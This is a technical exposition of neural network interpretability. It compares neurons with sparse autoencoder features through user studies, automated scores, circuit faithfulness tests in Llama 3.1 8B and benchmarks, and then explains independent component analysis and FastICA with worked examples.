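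Instead of choosing between two images, participants in the new study saw examples of a feature and either clicked where it would appear in a new image or described it in words. The 377 participants whose answers passed the quality checks judged features from six vision transformers. They were most confident about features from DINOv2, with an average rating of 3.68 out of 5, but their clicks were least accurate and their descriptions agreed least for those features. People can thus feel sure they have recognised a theme when others describe something different in the same examples. All the features came from SAEs, so the study doesn't show whether neurons would have done better or worse.

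### Language models

For language models, automated scores have largely replaced human participants. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced a method in which GPT-4 explains each neuron in GPT-2 from examples of its activations. A model then uses only the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other text, and the score measures how well the predictions match the real values. According to Bau Lab's course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, the scores were generally low and fell in deeper layers.

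OpenAI's researchers also searched for directions that were easier to explain. They started with a random direction, generated an explanation, adjusted the direction to raise the explanation's score, and repeated. This can produce directions with good explanations, but because the search selects for high scores, a high score is then weak evidence about the network.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* compared 100 random SAE features from Claude 3 Sonnet with 100 random MLP neurons, and found that the features were significantly more interpretable on average. The features also scored higher on an automated rating of how specific their activations were. When the researchers inspected 50 of each by hand, the neurons typically activated in several unrelated contexts. However, the SAE had about a million features, so each could represent a narrower theme than a neuron does, and narrower themes are easier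 to describe. Colin and colleagues point out that an earlier comparison by Bricken and colleagues relied on one author's ratings of 162 neurons and learned features.

More recent work suggests that interpretable directions can lie close to the neuron basis, in small groups of neurons, even when single neurons are hard to interpret. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) breaks MLP activations into features that each combine a group of neurons. This resembles the toy networks in which Elhage and colleagues found each feature on its own pair of neurons. The 2025 paper's features matched SAEs on interpretability benchmarks and were better for steering a model's behaviour. The same neurons contributed to several features, and broader and narrower features formed hierarchies.

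### What the strongest examples leave out

A neuron can appear to have a single theme because of the dataset a researcher uses. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a neuron in BERT, a language model, for which the sentences that activated it most in one dataset seemed to concern song titles. In a dataset of Wikipedia sentences, those that activated it most had nothing to do with song titles. Many neurons showed a clear pattern within each dataset, but the pattern differed between datasets. The survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023) gives an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets.

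Top examples can also make learned features look more interpretable than they are. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) sorted SAE features into five groups by how accurately they could be recognised. The best group stayed easy to recognise across the full range of activations, while accuracy for the others fell more sharply from the strongest examples to the weakest. A study that uses only top examples can therefore make mixed directions look almost as interpretable as pure ones. Elhage and colleagues lost confidence in their ratings of SoLU neurons for a similar reason.

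Different measures of interpretability also disagree with one another. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted OpenAI's score to images by captioning small patches of each picture. A language model inferred a feature's theme from the captions and then predicted its activation on other patches. The researchers checked this score in a user study and compared it with the usual measures for SAEs in vision models, such as sparsity, reconstruction accuracy and the similarity of the images that activate a feature most. The usual measures correlated neither with the new score nor with each other. The image-similarity measure closely resembles the score that Klindt and colleagues used, so the advantage they found for k-means might not hold under another measure.

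### Scores on networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether a high automated score requires a network to have learned anything. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of copies with random weights. Some copies used Pythia's original starting weights, and others had new random weights of the same scale as the trained ones. In one version, they kept the trained token embeddings and randomised everything else.

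For each SAE, a language model wrote explanations of 100 randomly chosen features. It then read text with some tokens marked and judged from the explanation whether the marks showed where the feature was active. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for trained and random models overlapped across the layers. The difference was larger in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had found that a similar score distinguished trained from random one-layer networks.

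As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, and the score fell almost to chance. This suggests that the random networks did so well because they still turn each word into a consistent vector. An SAE can then find a feature that responds to that word, and "activates on this word" is an accurate explanation of the feature, even though the pattern comes from the text.

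Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's strongest activations were spread over different tokens, to look for differences that the explanation score missed. In trained models, the spread increased with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random models, features generally remained tied to one or a few tokens, so the trained models had learned something that the explanation scores did not measure.

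The result from Heap and colleagues means that a higher average score for one basis may reflect how well that basis separates individual words. The best-known comparison of ICA with SAEs has the same weakness because it also relies on automated explanation scores. A fairer comparison would check whether training widens the gap between bases, as de Varda and colleagues did for matching scores. Heap and colleagues scored SAE features in the residual stream, not neurons, so their result does not show that neurons in random networks are equally interpretable.

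### Readable and used

A neuron could track a concept perfectly while later layers ignore its output, so an accurate description of when it activates does not show how the network uses it. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) therefore separates the claim that a neuron activates on all inputs that refer to a concept, and no others, from the claim that the neuron carries the concept's influence on the network's output. The researchers tested the second claim by intervening on the neuron's activation. They applied both tests to GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL. Even the explanations with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on the behaviour that the explanations implied.

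Colin and colleagues compared neurons with learned directions and also measured how much each direction influenced the output. They multiplied the direction's activation by the rate at which the network's class score changed with it. Learned directions mattered about as much as their matched neurons in ResNet-50 and slightly more in VGG16, so lower importance does not explain why they were easier to interpret. But this measure estimates the effect of small changes near the current activation. It does not show what removing the direction entirely would do, or whether the network uses it for the concept that participants recognised.

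## Tracing behaviour through individual neurons

Researchers can test whether a network uses certain neurons by changing their activations and recording how the output changes. To explain a whole behaviour, they look for a circuit, which is a set of units that produces it. If the network behaves normally when only the proposed circuit is working, and loses the behaviour when only that circuit is switched off, the circuit probably contains the units responsible. Researchers can then compare bases by the size of the circuit each one needs, without interpreting any unit. A basis that suits the network should need only a small circuit.

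### Keeping a circuit and removing it

The usual way to switch off a neuron is mean ablation, which replaces its activation with the average activation over a dataset, so that the neuron carries no information about the current input. A common measure of behaviour is the difference between two logits, the scores that a language model gives to possible next words. After "The parents", for example, the logit for "are" should be higher than the logit for "is".

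Arora and colleagues judge a circuit C by two numbers. Let m(M) be the average logit difference in the full model, and m(C) the difference when every unit outside the circuit is ablated. Let m(not C) be the difference when only the circuit is ablated, and m(∅) the difference when all the units are. Then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

completeness = (m(not C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

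A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. The name "completeness" is confusing, because a low score means the circuit is complete.

Suppose a model's preference for "are" depends on three neurons. With all three set to their average activations, the logit difference is 1. Neuron A adds 6, B adds 3 and C adds 1, so the full model reaches 11. A circuit of A and B reaches 10, which gives a faithfulness of (10 − 1)/(11 − 1) = 0.9. Ablating A and B leaves a difference of 2, so completeness is (2 − 1)/(11 − 1) = 0.1.

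The two scores add up to 1 here only because the neurons' effects add up. Suppose that a fourth neuron, D, is a copy of A, and that the next layer uses the larger of the two. The full model still reaches 11, and the circuit of A and B still has a faithfulness of 0.9. But when we ablate A and B, the next layer uses D instead, and the difference falls only to 8. Completeness is now 0.7, which shows that the circuit is missing something. Adding D to the circuit brings completeness back to 0.1.

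### Agreement circuits in Llama 3.1 8B

In work presented at ICML 2026, Arora and colleagues used these scores to compare neurons with SAE features. Their main test was subject-verb agreement, a standard benchmark with four sentence patterns. It uses pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. The simplest pattern pairs "The parents" with "The parent". In the others, the subject and verb are further apart, as in "The secretaries near the cars", or the sentence contains a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like". For each pattern, they used 300 pairs to choose a circuit and 40 new pairs to test it.

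They gave every unit an attribution score, which estimates its effect on the logit difference, and built circuits from the highest-scoring units. They then plotted faithfulness and completeness against circuit size. They counted a neuron separately at each position in the sentence, so one neuron could appear in a circuit several times.

The neuron circuits used the coordinates of the MLP activations, MLP outputs, attention outputs or residual stream. The SAE circuits used features from Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs, at the last three of these sites. Each SAE has eight times as many features as its site has dimensions. The part of the activation vector that an SAE fails to reconstruct could also be a node in the circuit.

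Switching from MLP outputs to MLP activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller and removed much of the neurons' disadvantage compared with SAE features. The researchers found a similar reduction in Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model from Google.

The two sides of the comparison were not quite equivalent, because the neurons came from the MLP activations and the MLP SAEs were trained on the MLP outputs. The result shows that neurons can compete with commonly used SAEs, but an SAE trained on the activations might give even smaller circuits.

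### A better attribution method

After this first change, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. Arora and colleagues suspected that the attribution method was the cause. Ablating a neuron and rerunning the model measures its effect exactly, but Llama 3.1 8B has about 460,000 MLP neurons, too many to ablate one at a time. Researchers therefore estimate the effect from gradients, which give the rate at which the logit difference changes with each activation.

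The standard method, integrated gradients, moves a neuron's activation in small steps from its value on the counterfactual sentence, v(x′), to its value on the original, v(x). The score is

(v(x) − v(x′)) × the average of ∂m/∂v over the steps.

The researchers used ten steps, each of which requires a backward pass through the model. The estimates can be noisy in deep networks.

Their alternative, RelP, needs only one backward pass. It computes the gradient in a simplified copy of the model that gives the same output on the current sentence but treats most nonlinear steps as linear:

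1. In each attention layer, hold the attention weights fixed, so that the output is a fixed weighted sum.
2. In each RMSNorm, hold the divisor fixed.
3. In each MLP, hold part of the nonlinearity fixed. Llama uses SiLU, which multiplies its input by the sigmoid of that input, and RelP treats the sigmoid as a constant.
4. Halve the gradients that pass through the product of gate and value in each MLP.

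The last step prevents double counting. If a neuron's gate input is 2 and its value is 3, the sigmoid of 2 is about 0.88 and the activation is 0.88 × 2 × 3 = 5.28. Multiplying each input by its gradient attributes 5.28 to both the gate and the value, which adds up to twice the activation. Halving gives each of them 2.64.

A neuron's RelP score is the change in its activation between the two sentences, multiplied by this modified gradient. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four patterns. Neurons now did as well as SAE features. The simplifications affect only which neurons are chosen, because the researchers ablated the resulting circuits in the original model.

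RelP improved the results only slightly for SAEs trained on MLP outputs and not at all for those trained on the residual stream. Part of the neurons' earlier disadvantage therefore came from the method used to rank them. The researchers also tested RelP on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues introduced in *MIB* (2025). One part of this benchmark scores circuits of whole attention heads and MLPs by how far their faithfulness is from 1, averaged over many circuit sizes. On Llama 3.1 8B, RelP did no better on this part than an older gradient method, and both had an average error of 0.08.

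Paired sentences are easy to write for agreement but not for most behaviours. When Arora and colleagues gave the attribution methods only the original sentences and measured each activation's change from zero, MLP activations still produced much smaller circuits than the other sites.

The connections between neurons were far less sparse. The researchers took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons for each example, which can have up to 500,000 connections between them, and removed the lowest-scoring connections. The best method needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. So a few hundred neurons may be enough for the behaviour, but there are too many connections for a person to read.

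### Is the privileged basis responsible?

Arora and colleagues suggest that MLP activations work better than MLP outputs because the elementwise nonlinearity gives them a privileged basis. In an appendix, they show that attribution scores vary more for MLP activations than for MLP outputs and include more extreme values. A method that picks the units with the largest scores first therefore needs fewer of them to reach the same total effect. The important MLP activations are also spread fairly evenly through the model's layers, while the important MLP outputs are concentrated in the last two.

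These statistics explain why the circuits are small, but they don't isolate the effect of the basis, because the activations and outputs also differ in other ways. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activation vector has 3.5 times as many entries as the output vector, and the output matrix mixes the activations before they reach the output. A direct test would apply a random rotation to each layer's activations and search for circuits among the rotated coordinates. This would keep the site the same and change only the axes, and the next matrix could undo the rotation so that the model behaved identically. Arora and colleagues did not run this test.

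A two-neuron example shows what the test would measure. Suppose the neurons' activations differ by (2, 0) between the paired sentences and the gradients are (3, 1). The first neuron contributes 2 × 3 = 6 and the second contributes nothing, so a circuit needs only the first. On the rotated axes (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), the activations differ by (1.6, −1.2) and the gradients are (3, −1), so the contributions are 4.8 and 1.2. The total is still 6, but a complete circuit needs both coordinates. In a layer with over 14,000 neurons, a random rotation could spread the same effect across thousands of coordinates.

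Given the extreme attribution scores, neurons would probably pass this test easily. Comparing them with axes fitted to the activations would be a harder test, and researchers have also intervened on ICA components.

### From Dallas to Austin

Agreement is a simple behaviour, so Arora and colleagues also looked for intermediate steps of reasoning. They asked the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A model might answer this by first identifying the state as Texas and then recalling its capital, Austin. Lindsey and colleagues had already used cross-layer transcoders to find such steps in a different model. Like SAEs, these transcoders learn a large dictionary of sparse features.

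For the Dallas question, the researchers kept every neuron whose RelP score was at least 0.5% of the sum of the five highest logits, which left 257 neurons. Using automated descriptions, they picked 23 that seemed relevant and sorted them into six groups, which matched the categories that Lindsey and colleagues found. For example, two neurons formed a "Texas" group, and four formed a group that promoted naming a capital.

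To test these labels, the researchers multiplied the activations in each group by a number between −4 and 4. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the way they expected from the labels. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named capitals of other states. Scaling the group labelled "state" did not change the top answer.

They then studied one neuron from the group that promoted naming a capital across all 50 questions. In most cases, changing only this neuron's activation could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This is strong evidence that a single neuron can control one step of a task.

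The evidence for the whole circuit is weaker. The researchers chose the 23 neurons partly because their descriptions made sense, so the explanation omits 234 other high-scoring neurons. They also chose a steering strength for each group and did not report steering random groups of the same size. That control would show how often large changes to a few influential neurons produce a result that seems meaningful.

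### Short lists of neurons with several meanings

A circuit can be short even if each of its neurons has several meanings. In the earlier French example, the second neuron's activation is 2 for *maisons* and 0.8 for *maison*. "French" contributes 0.8 to both, so it cancels when we subtract, and the whole difference of 1.2 comes from "plural". Attribution would therefore identify this neuron as tracking number but would not show that it also responds to French.

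Faithfulness and completeness measure only one behaviour, so neither penalises a circuit for including a neuron that also affects other behaviours. To penalise it, a test would also have to check whether changing the neuron affects those behaviours.

Arora and colleagues describe several mixed neurons in their circuit for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars". The highest-scoring neuron at the subject noun is in layer 19 and has strong negative activations on English plural subjects. Its positive activations are less clean, but seem to occur on plural forms of the verb "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. At the last word before the verb, the highest-scoring neuron is positive for the English pronoun "it" and negative for some Russian nouns and pronouns. Llama's gated units can have strong activations of either sign, so one neuron can respond to two different things, one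 for each sign.

The circuit still has a sensible structure. At the subject noun, it relies mainly on neurons in the middle layers that track whether the noun is plural, and just before the verb, on neurons in the last layers that track whether the verb should be singular or plural. Some of its neurons also have clear themes. For example, one responds before forms of "to be" in several languages.

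Addition gives an even clearer example of a neuron that is precise in one task but hard to label in general. The researchers gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose attribution scores separated sums ending in a particular digit from the rest. For one neuron in layer 21, a randomly chosen sum ending in 1 has a higher score than a randomly chosen sum ending in another digit 99.9% of the time. Yet the neuron's automated description is about the word "and" before lists. Another neuron picks out sums ending in 7, but its description is about years in discussions of US presidents.

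With so many neurons, some might match a final digit by chance. To check this, the researchers looked for neurons that tracked the remainder after division by numbers from 2 to 9. They found almost none, apart from one for 2 and one for 5, which both divide 10. This suggests that the matches with final digits are not due to chance.

### Rival benchmarks

The second part of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests whether a method can find where a model represents a particular variable. For example, a model that adds 17 and 25 might represent whether to carry a one. Mueller and colleagues run the model on 17 + 25 but replace the supposed carry features with their values from 30 + 47, which has no carry. If the features represent only the carry, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of cases in which the model gives the predicted answer.

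They learned a mask that selects the useful coordinates, then did the same for SAE features and principal components. They also tested distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns new directions specifically for the variable, giving it an advantage over the others. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The first two variables come from multiple-choice science questions.

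| Method | Answer symbol | Position of the answer | Carried one |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 88 (99) | 74 (84) | 54 (65) |
| Mask over original coordinates | 85 (100) | 69 (82) | 47 (58) |
| Mask over principal components | 84 (100) | 72 (83) | 37 (56) |
| Mask over SAE features | 74 (94) | 55 (67) | 38 (55) |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than neurons, but they use "neuron" for any coordinate of a hidden vector, and the vectors in these tests come from the residual stream. The result therefore agrees with Arora and colleagues that SAEs have no clear advantage, but it does not show that MLP neurons are good units. It is also little evidence that the residual stream has special axes. Principal components, which are a rotation of the original coordinates, did about as well on two of the three variables. On the third, the original coordinates did clearly better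 on average but barely better in the best layer.

An older benchmark, *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), was less favourable to neurons. It tested whether methods could separate facts about the same thing. If we replace the "continent" feature of Paris with that of Tokyo, the model should place Paris in Asia but still say that its people speak French. The score averages how often the chosen fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. This kind of test would expose the neuron that mixes "plural" with "French".

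In the residual stream of Llama 2 7B, SAE features scored 48.6% on new entities, a mask over the original coordinates 52.2%, and DAS 56.5%. A version of DAS trained to leave the other facts unchanged scored 60.1%. Huang and colleagues took these results as evidence that interpretability methods need features distributed across neurons. The mask's lead over SAE features is less informative, because Huang and colleagues trained the mask directly on interventions but chose the SAE features with a linear classifier. Mueller and colleagues' comparison is fairer because it uses the same kind of mask for the original coordinates and the SAE features.

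RAVEL does not contradict the agreement results, because it tested the residual stream instead of MLP activations and required that a method isolate one fact from others. A set of neurons can be sufficient for a behaviour without isolating the variable behind it.

The best units may not be linear directions. The *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, in which methods that used nonlinear functions or small neural networks were substantially better at finding variables. However, a flexible enough function might construct a variable from information that the model itself does not combine.

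### Features made from several neurons

If single neurons are too mixed and unrestricted directions ignore how the MLP works, small groups of neurons offer a compromise. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, put the activations for n tokens into a matrix A, with one row per neuron, and approximate it as

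A ≈ ZY.

Each column of Z is a feature that gives each neuron a positive or negative weight. The entries of Y are non-negative and show how strongly each feature is present at each token. Features can therefore only add to one another, which tends to produce recognisable parts. After fitting each column of Z, the method keeps only the largest weights, so each feature uses a limited share of the neurons. The features remain tied to the neuron basis without requiring each neuron to have a single meaning.

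To test the features, Shafran and colleagues asked a language model to describe the texts that activated each one most, then write five sentences that matched the description and five neutral ones. With 100 features per layer, more than three quarters responded more strongly to the matching sentences, though this standard is lenient because any positive difference counts. The features scored about as well as or better than public SAEs trained on MLP outputs. They also scored higher than SAEs trained on the same activations with the same number of features, although the researchers acknowledge that these small SAEs might have improved with more tuning.

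In a causal test, researchers amplified each feature while the model continued the prompt "I think that", and checked whether the text moved towards the concept in the feature's description and stayed fluent. These features did better than SAE features and a strong supervised method, which finds a direction by subtracting the average activation on text without a concept from the average on text with it.

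Shafran and colleagues also factorised the features themselves, which combined narrow features, such as those for JavaScript and Python, into a broader one for programming. The features for different weekdays shared a core set of neurons, and each day also had its own neurons that promoted or suppressed particular days. A core neuron could therefore belong in the circuit for any weekday, so its activation alone would not identify the day.

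## How independent component analysis chooses a basis

ICA derives a basis from a network's activations alone, without using its weights. Circuit searches and benchmarks, by contrast, compare bases that someone has already chosen. ICA assumes that each activation vector is a mixture of hidden quantities that vary independently, and it estimates those quantities from the mixtures.

Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, introduce the method with the cocktail-party problem. Two people are talking at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, with weights that depend on its distance from each speaker. If we knew the weights, we could recover the voices by solving two equations. ICA has to find both the weights and the voices from the recordings. To do this, it assumes that the voices are statistically independent, meaning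 that knowing the value of one at a given moment doesn't help us predict the value of the other.

### The mixing model

The model behind ICA is

x = As.

Here x is the observed vector, s is the list of hidden sources, and A is an unknown mixing matrix. If a₁, a₂, … are the columns of A, then x = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + …. *Toy Models of Superposition* builds an activation vector from features with a sum of the same form, where each source is a feature's strength and the matching column is its direction. Anyone who treats features as directions therefore already accepts the linear part of the model, but the independence of the features is an extra assumption.

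Suppose that two neurons have activations x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₂. The first source adds to the activations along (1, 0) and the second along (1, 1), so their directions are 45 degrees apart. To read the first source, we have to compute x₁ − x₂, which is the dot product of x with (1, −1). Using (1, 0) instead would give s₁ + s₂. When the sources' directions are not perpendicular, each source has a writing direction, a column of A, and a different reading direction, a row of the inverse of A. Liu and Han use the reading directions to detect when a component is active in a language model, and the writing directions to change the model's activations.

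### What decorrelation leaves open

We can look for independent sources by removing the correlations between the observed variables. Suppose both sources have variance one. The activations x₁ and x₂ are correlated because both contain s₂, but we can combine them into two uncorrelated variables. The sources are one such pair. Another is (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₂ − s₁)/√2, which we get from x₁/√2 and √2x₂ − x₁/√2. Both pairs also have variance one, so we can't tell from the correlations which pair contains the sources.

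The same problem arises in any number of dimensions. Let C be the covariance matrix of x, which contains the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair. A matrix W makes the outputs Wx uncorrelated with variance one if WCWᵀ = I. As in a linear network, rotating a solution gives another solution, because (QW)C(QW)ᵀ = QQᵀ = I for any rotation Q.

Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses a basis by requiring the directions to be perpendicular in the original space as well as uncorrelated, and it ranks them by variance. Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, points out that PCA can impose independence only up to second order, meaning that it uses variances and covariances but no higher-order statistics. In the two-neuron example, the principal components lie at about 32 and 122 degrees, while the sources' directions are at 0 and 45 degrees. PCA finds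 the sources only if their directions are perpendicular and their variances differ. If the data have the same variance in every direction, PCA does not single out a basis.

### Why mixtures look more Gaussian than their sources

ICA gets the missing information from the shape of the distributions. According to the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent variables tends towards a Gaussian distribution. Even a sum of two is usually closer to Gaussian than either variable alone. A direction that mixes several sources should therefore look more Gaussian than one that isolates a single source, so ICA looks for the least Gaussian directions.

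Excess kurtosis makes this precise. For a variable y with mean zero and variance one, it is E[y⁴] − 3, where E is the average over inputs. Elhage and colleagues applied kurtosis to the entries of an activation vector in the residual stream, whereas ICA follows one direction across many inputs. If y = z₁s₁ + z₂s₂ + … and the sources are independent with variance one, then

kurt(y) = z₁⁴ kurt(s₁) + z₂⁴ kurt(s₂) + …

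The squares of the weights must add up to one for y to have variance one. Spreading the weight over several sources reduces the sum of their fourth powers, so mixing lowers the kurtosis.

Two independent sources can model rare features, which are usually absent and occasionally strong. Each source is 0 with probability 0.9, √10 with probability 0.05, and −√10 with probability 0.05. Its variance is 0.1 × 10 = 1 and its average fourth power is 0.1 × 100 = 10, so its excess kurtosis is 10 − 3 = 7. The projection of the two sources onto a direction at angle t to the first source's axis has excess kurtosis 7(cos⁴t + sin⁴t).

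| Angle from the first source's axis | Excess kurtosis, these sources | Excess kurtosis, Gaussian sources |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 7 | 0 |
| 15° | 6.1 | 0 |
| 30° | 4.4 | 0 |
| 45° | 3.5 | 0 |
| 90° | 7 | 0 |

The kurtosis peaks on the two true axes and is lowest halfway between them. At 45 degrees the two mixtures are uncorrelated but not independent, and PCA does not detect this kind of dependence. For example, (s₁ + s₂)/√2 reaches its largest value only when both sources equal √10, so (s₂ − s₁)/√2 must then be zero.

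Mixing more sources brings the distribution closer to a Gaussian. A direction that combines 100 of these sources equally has an excess kurtosis of only 0.07. This fits Liu and Han's expectation that random directions look nearly Gaussian.

If both sources are Gaussian, the excess kurtosis is zero at every angle. No other statistic can identify the original axes either, because the joint distribution of two independent Gaussians with equal variance depends only on the distance from the origin, so it is the same after any rotation.

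### From non-Gaussian to independent

The central limit theorem makes the search for non-Gaussian directions plausible, but Hyvärinen and Oja call this argument heuristic and give a rigorous one based on mutual information. Mutual information measures how much a set of variables reveal about one another, and it is zero only if they are independent. When the outputs y₁, y₂, … are uncorrelated and have variance one,

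I(y₁, y₂, …) = constant − J(y₁) − J(y₂) − …

J is negentropy, the entropy of a Gaussian variable with the same variance as y minus the entropy of y. Entropy measures how unpredictable a variable is, and a Gaussian has the highest entropy of any variable with a given variance. Negentropy is therefore zero for a Gaussian and positive for anything else. Making the outputs as independent as possible is the same as maximizing the sum of their negentropies.

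The formula requires the outputs to be uncorrelated. *Dependence, Correlation and Gaussianity in Independent Component Analysis* (Cardoso, 2003) removes that restriction and shows that, under linear changes of coordinates, mutual information splits into a correlation term and a non-Gaussianity term. PCA deals only with the correlation term, while ICA deals with both.

### FastICA step by step

FastICA, the algorithm that Liu and Han adapted for language models, first removes the correlations and then searches for the right rotation.

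1. Centre the data by subtracting the average vector.
2. Whiten the data so that every direction has variance one. If the covariance matrix is C = EDEᵀ, where E holds its eigenvectors and the diagonal matrix D its eigenvalues, replace x with ED^(−1/2)Eᵀx.
3. Choose a random direction w of length one.
4. Replace w with w⁺ = E[x g(wᵀx)] − E[g′(wᵀx)] w.
5. Divide w⁺ by its length, and repeat from step 4 until the direction stops changing.

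In steps 4 and 5, x stands for the whitened data, and E[…] is again an average over inputs.

Whitening leaves only a rotation to find. On a scatter plot, the two rare sources form a cross. About 81% of the points lie at the centre, where both sources are zero. Another 18% lie on the arms, and 1% lie off them. Mixing tilts and stretches the arms so that they point along the columns of A. Whitening makes them perpendicular and equally long again, so a rotation is enough to line them up with the axes. In n dimensions, whitening reduces the number of unknowns from n² to n(n − 1)/2, which is just under half.

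FastICA measures non-Gaussianity with an approximation to negentropy:

J(y) ∝ (E[G(y)] − E[G(ν)])².

Here ν is a Gaussian variable with variance one, and g in step 4 is the derivative of G. Choosing G(y) = y⁴ gives a measure based on kurtosis, but fourth powers make it sensitive to outliers. In a sample of 10,000 inputs, a single value of 20 adds 16 to the average fourth power, which is otherwise only 10 for the rare sources above. Hyvärinen and Oja therefore recommend functions that grow more slowly, such as G(y) = log cosh y, which Liu and Han also use. The value of 20 adds only about 0.002 to the average of this function. That average is about 0.375 for a Gaussian, 0.299 for the two rare sources mixed at 45 degrees, and 0.247 for either source alone. Each source alone is further from the Gaussian value than the mixture is, so this measure also favours the true axes.

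The update in step 4 comes from Newton's method, a standard way of solving equations by successive approximation. The first term pulls w towards inputs with large projections onto it. The second subtracts the pull that Gaussian data would produce. If the data are Gaussian, the two terms cancel and the update gives no direction. In a finite sample, though, chance irregularities would still produce one.

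The update works quickly on the layer that mixes "plural" and "French". Suppose these two features behave like the rare sources. Their directions are (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), so the first neuron's activation is 0.8 times "plural" minus 0.6 times "French". The layer is already white because the directions are perpendicular and the sources have equal variance, so PCA cannot single out any axes.

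With g(y) = y³, the update multiplies the cube of each source's weight by that source's kurtosis. Both sources have the same kurtosis, so after rescaling only the cubing matters. Starting from the first neuron's axis gives the following sequence.

| Updates | Weight on "plural" | Weight on "French" | Angle from the "plural" axis | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | −0.60 | 36.9° | 3.77 |
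| 1 | 0.92 | −0.39 | 22.9° | 5.20 |
| 2 | 0.997 | −0.075 | 4.3° | 6.92 |
| 3 | 1.000 | −0.0004 | 0.02° | 7.00 |

Cubing shrinks the smaller weight much faster than the larger one, so three updates are enough to isolate "plural". A start at exactly 45 degrees would never move, because both weights would shrink equally, but a random start almost never lands there. Hyvärinen and Oja report that convergence is cubic, or at least quadratic, when the ICA model holds. But Liu and Han had to modify the algorithm to get it to converge on activations from many layers of real language models.

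To find further components, FastICA has to avoid returning to ones it has already found. It can find them one at a time, removing each new direction's overlap with the earlier ones after every update. It can also treat all the directions equally by updating them together and replacing W with (WWᵀ)^(−1/2)W to make them perpendicular. The directions are perpendicular only in the whitened space.

### When the answer is unique

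Researchers had been separating mixed signals since 1985 without a good explanation of why their methods worked. Comon supplied one in the early 1990s by proving when independence is enough to recover the sources. The theorem assumes that x = As, that no source is constant, and that:

- the sources are independent of one another;
- at most one of them is Gaussian;
- there are no more sources than observed dimensions, and no column of A is a combination of the others.

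If W is an invertible matrix that makes the entries of Wx independent, then each entry is one of the original sources multiplied by a non-zero number. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, state that when there are as many sources as dimensions, the data determine the mixing matrix if and only if at most one source is Gaussian.

The proof rests on a theorem that Darmois and Skitovich published independently in 1953. If two weighted sums of independent variables are themselves independent, then any variable that appears in both sums must be Gaussian or constant. Pavan and Miranda (2018) go through the theorem's proof in *On the Darmois-Skitovich Theorem and Spatial Independence in Blind Source Separation*. It uses each variable's characteristic function, which is a transform of its probability distribution. Taking the logarithm of this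 function turns sums of independent variables into sums of functions. If the two weighted sums are independent, the logarithm must be a polynomial for every shared variable, which is true only of Gaussians and constants.

Suppose there are two sources, s₁ and s₂, and s₁ is not Gaussian. Suppose also that ICA returns two independent outputs, y₁ = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ and y₂ = b₁s₁ + b₂s₂. By the theorem, s₁ can appear in only one output, say y₁, so b₁ is zero and y₂ is a multiple of s₂. If y₁ also contained some s₂, it would be correlated with y₂, which contradicts their independence. So y₁ is a multiple of s₁, even if s₂ is Gaussian. The argument fails if both sources are Gaussian, because the theorem then doesn't prevent either source from appearing in both outputs.

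Pavan and Miranda also point out that the outputs need only be independent in pairs. Under Comon's conditions, if every pair is independent, the outputs are the sources and are all jointly independent. This makes the result easier to use, because checking pairs is much simpler than checking every combination of hundreds of variables.

ICA cannot determine the order, sign or scale of the sources. We can double a source and halve its column of A, or reverse the sign of both, without changing x. Researchers usually fix the scale by giving every source a variance of one, but the sign remains arbitrary. A component that is positive for plurals in one run of ICA might be negative for them in another.

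ICA leaves nearly the same freedom in the choice of basis as a ReLU layer does, except that a ReLU layer also fixes the sign of each axis. The architecture determines a ReLU layer's axes, but ICA's axes depend on the statistics of the activations, so they could change if we fed the same network different text.

Superposition breaks the condition on the number of sources. Wang and Seigal show that the directions can sometimes still be recovered, but the source values cannot. FastICA returns a set of directions whether or not the conditions hold, so getting a basis from it is not evidence that independent sources exist.

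### Why the mixing has to be linear

Independence no longer determines the sources uniquely if we allow any reversible nonlinear mixing. Given two independent sources with continuous distributions, we can stretch or compress the scale of each until both are Gaussian with equal variance, then rotate the pair by 45 degrees. The two new variables are also independent, because independent Gaussians with equal variance stay independent after a rotation. Reversing the stretching and compressing then gives two independent variables with the same distributions as the original sources, although each depends on both sources.

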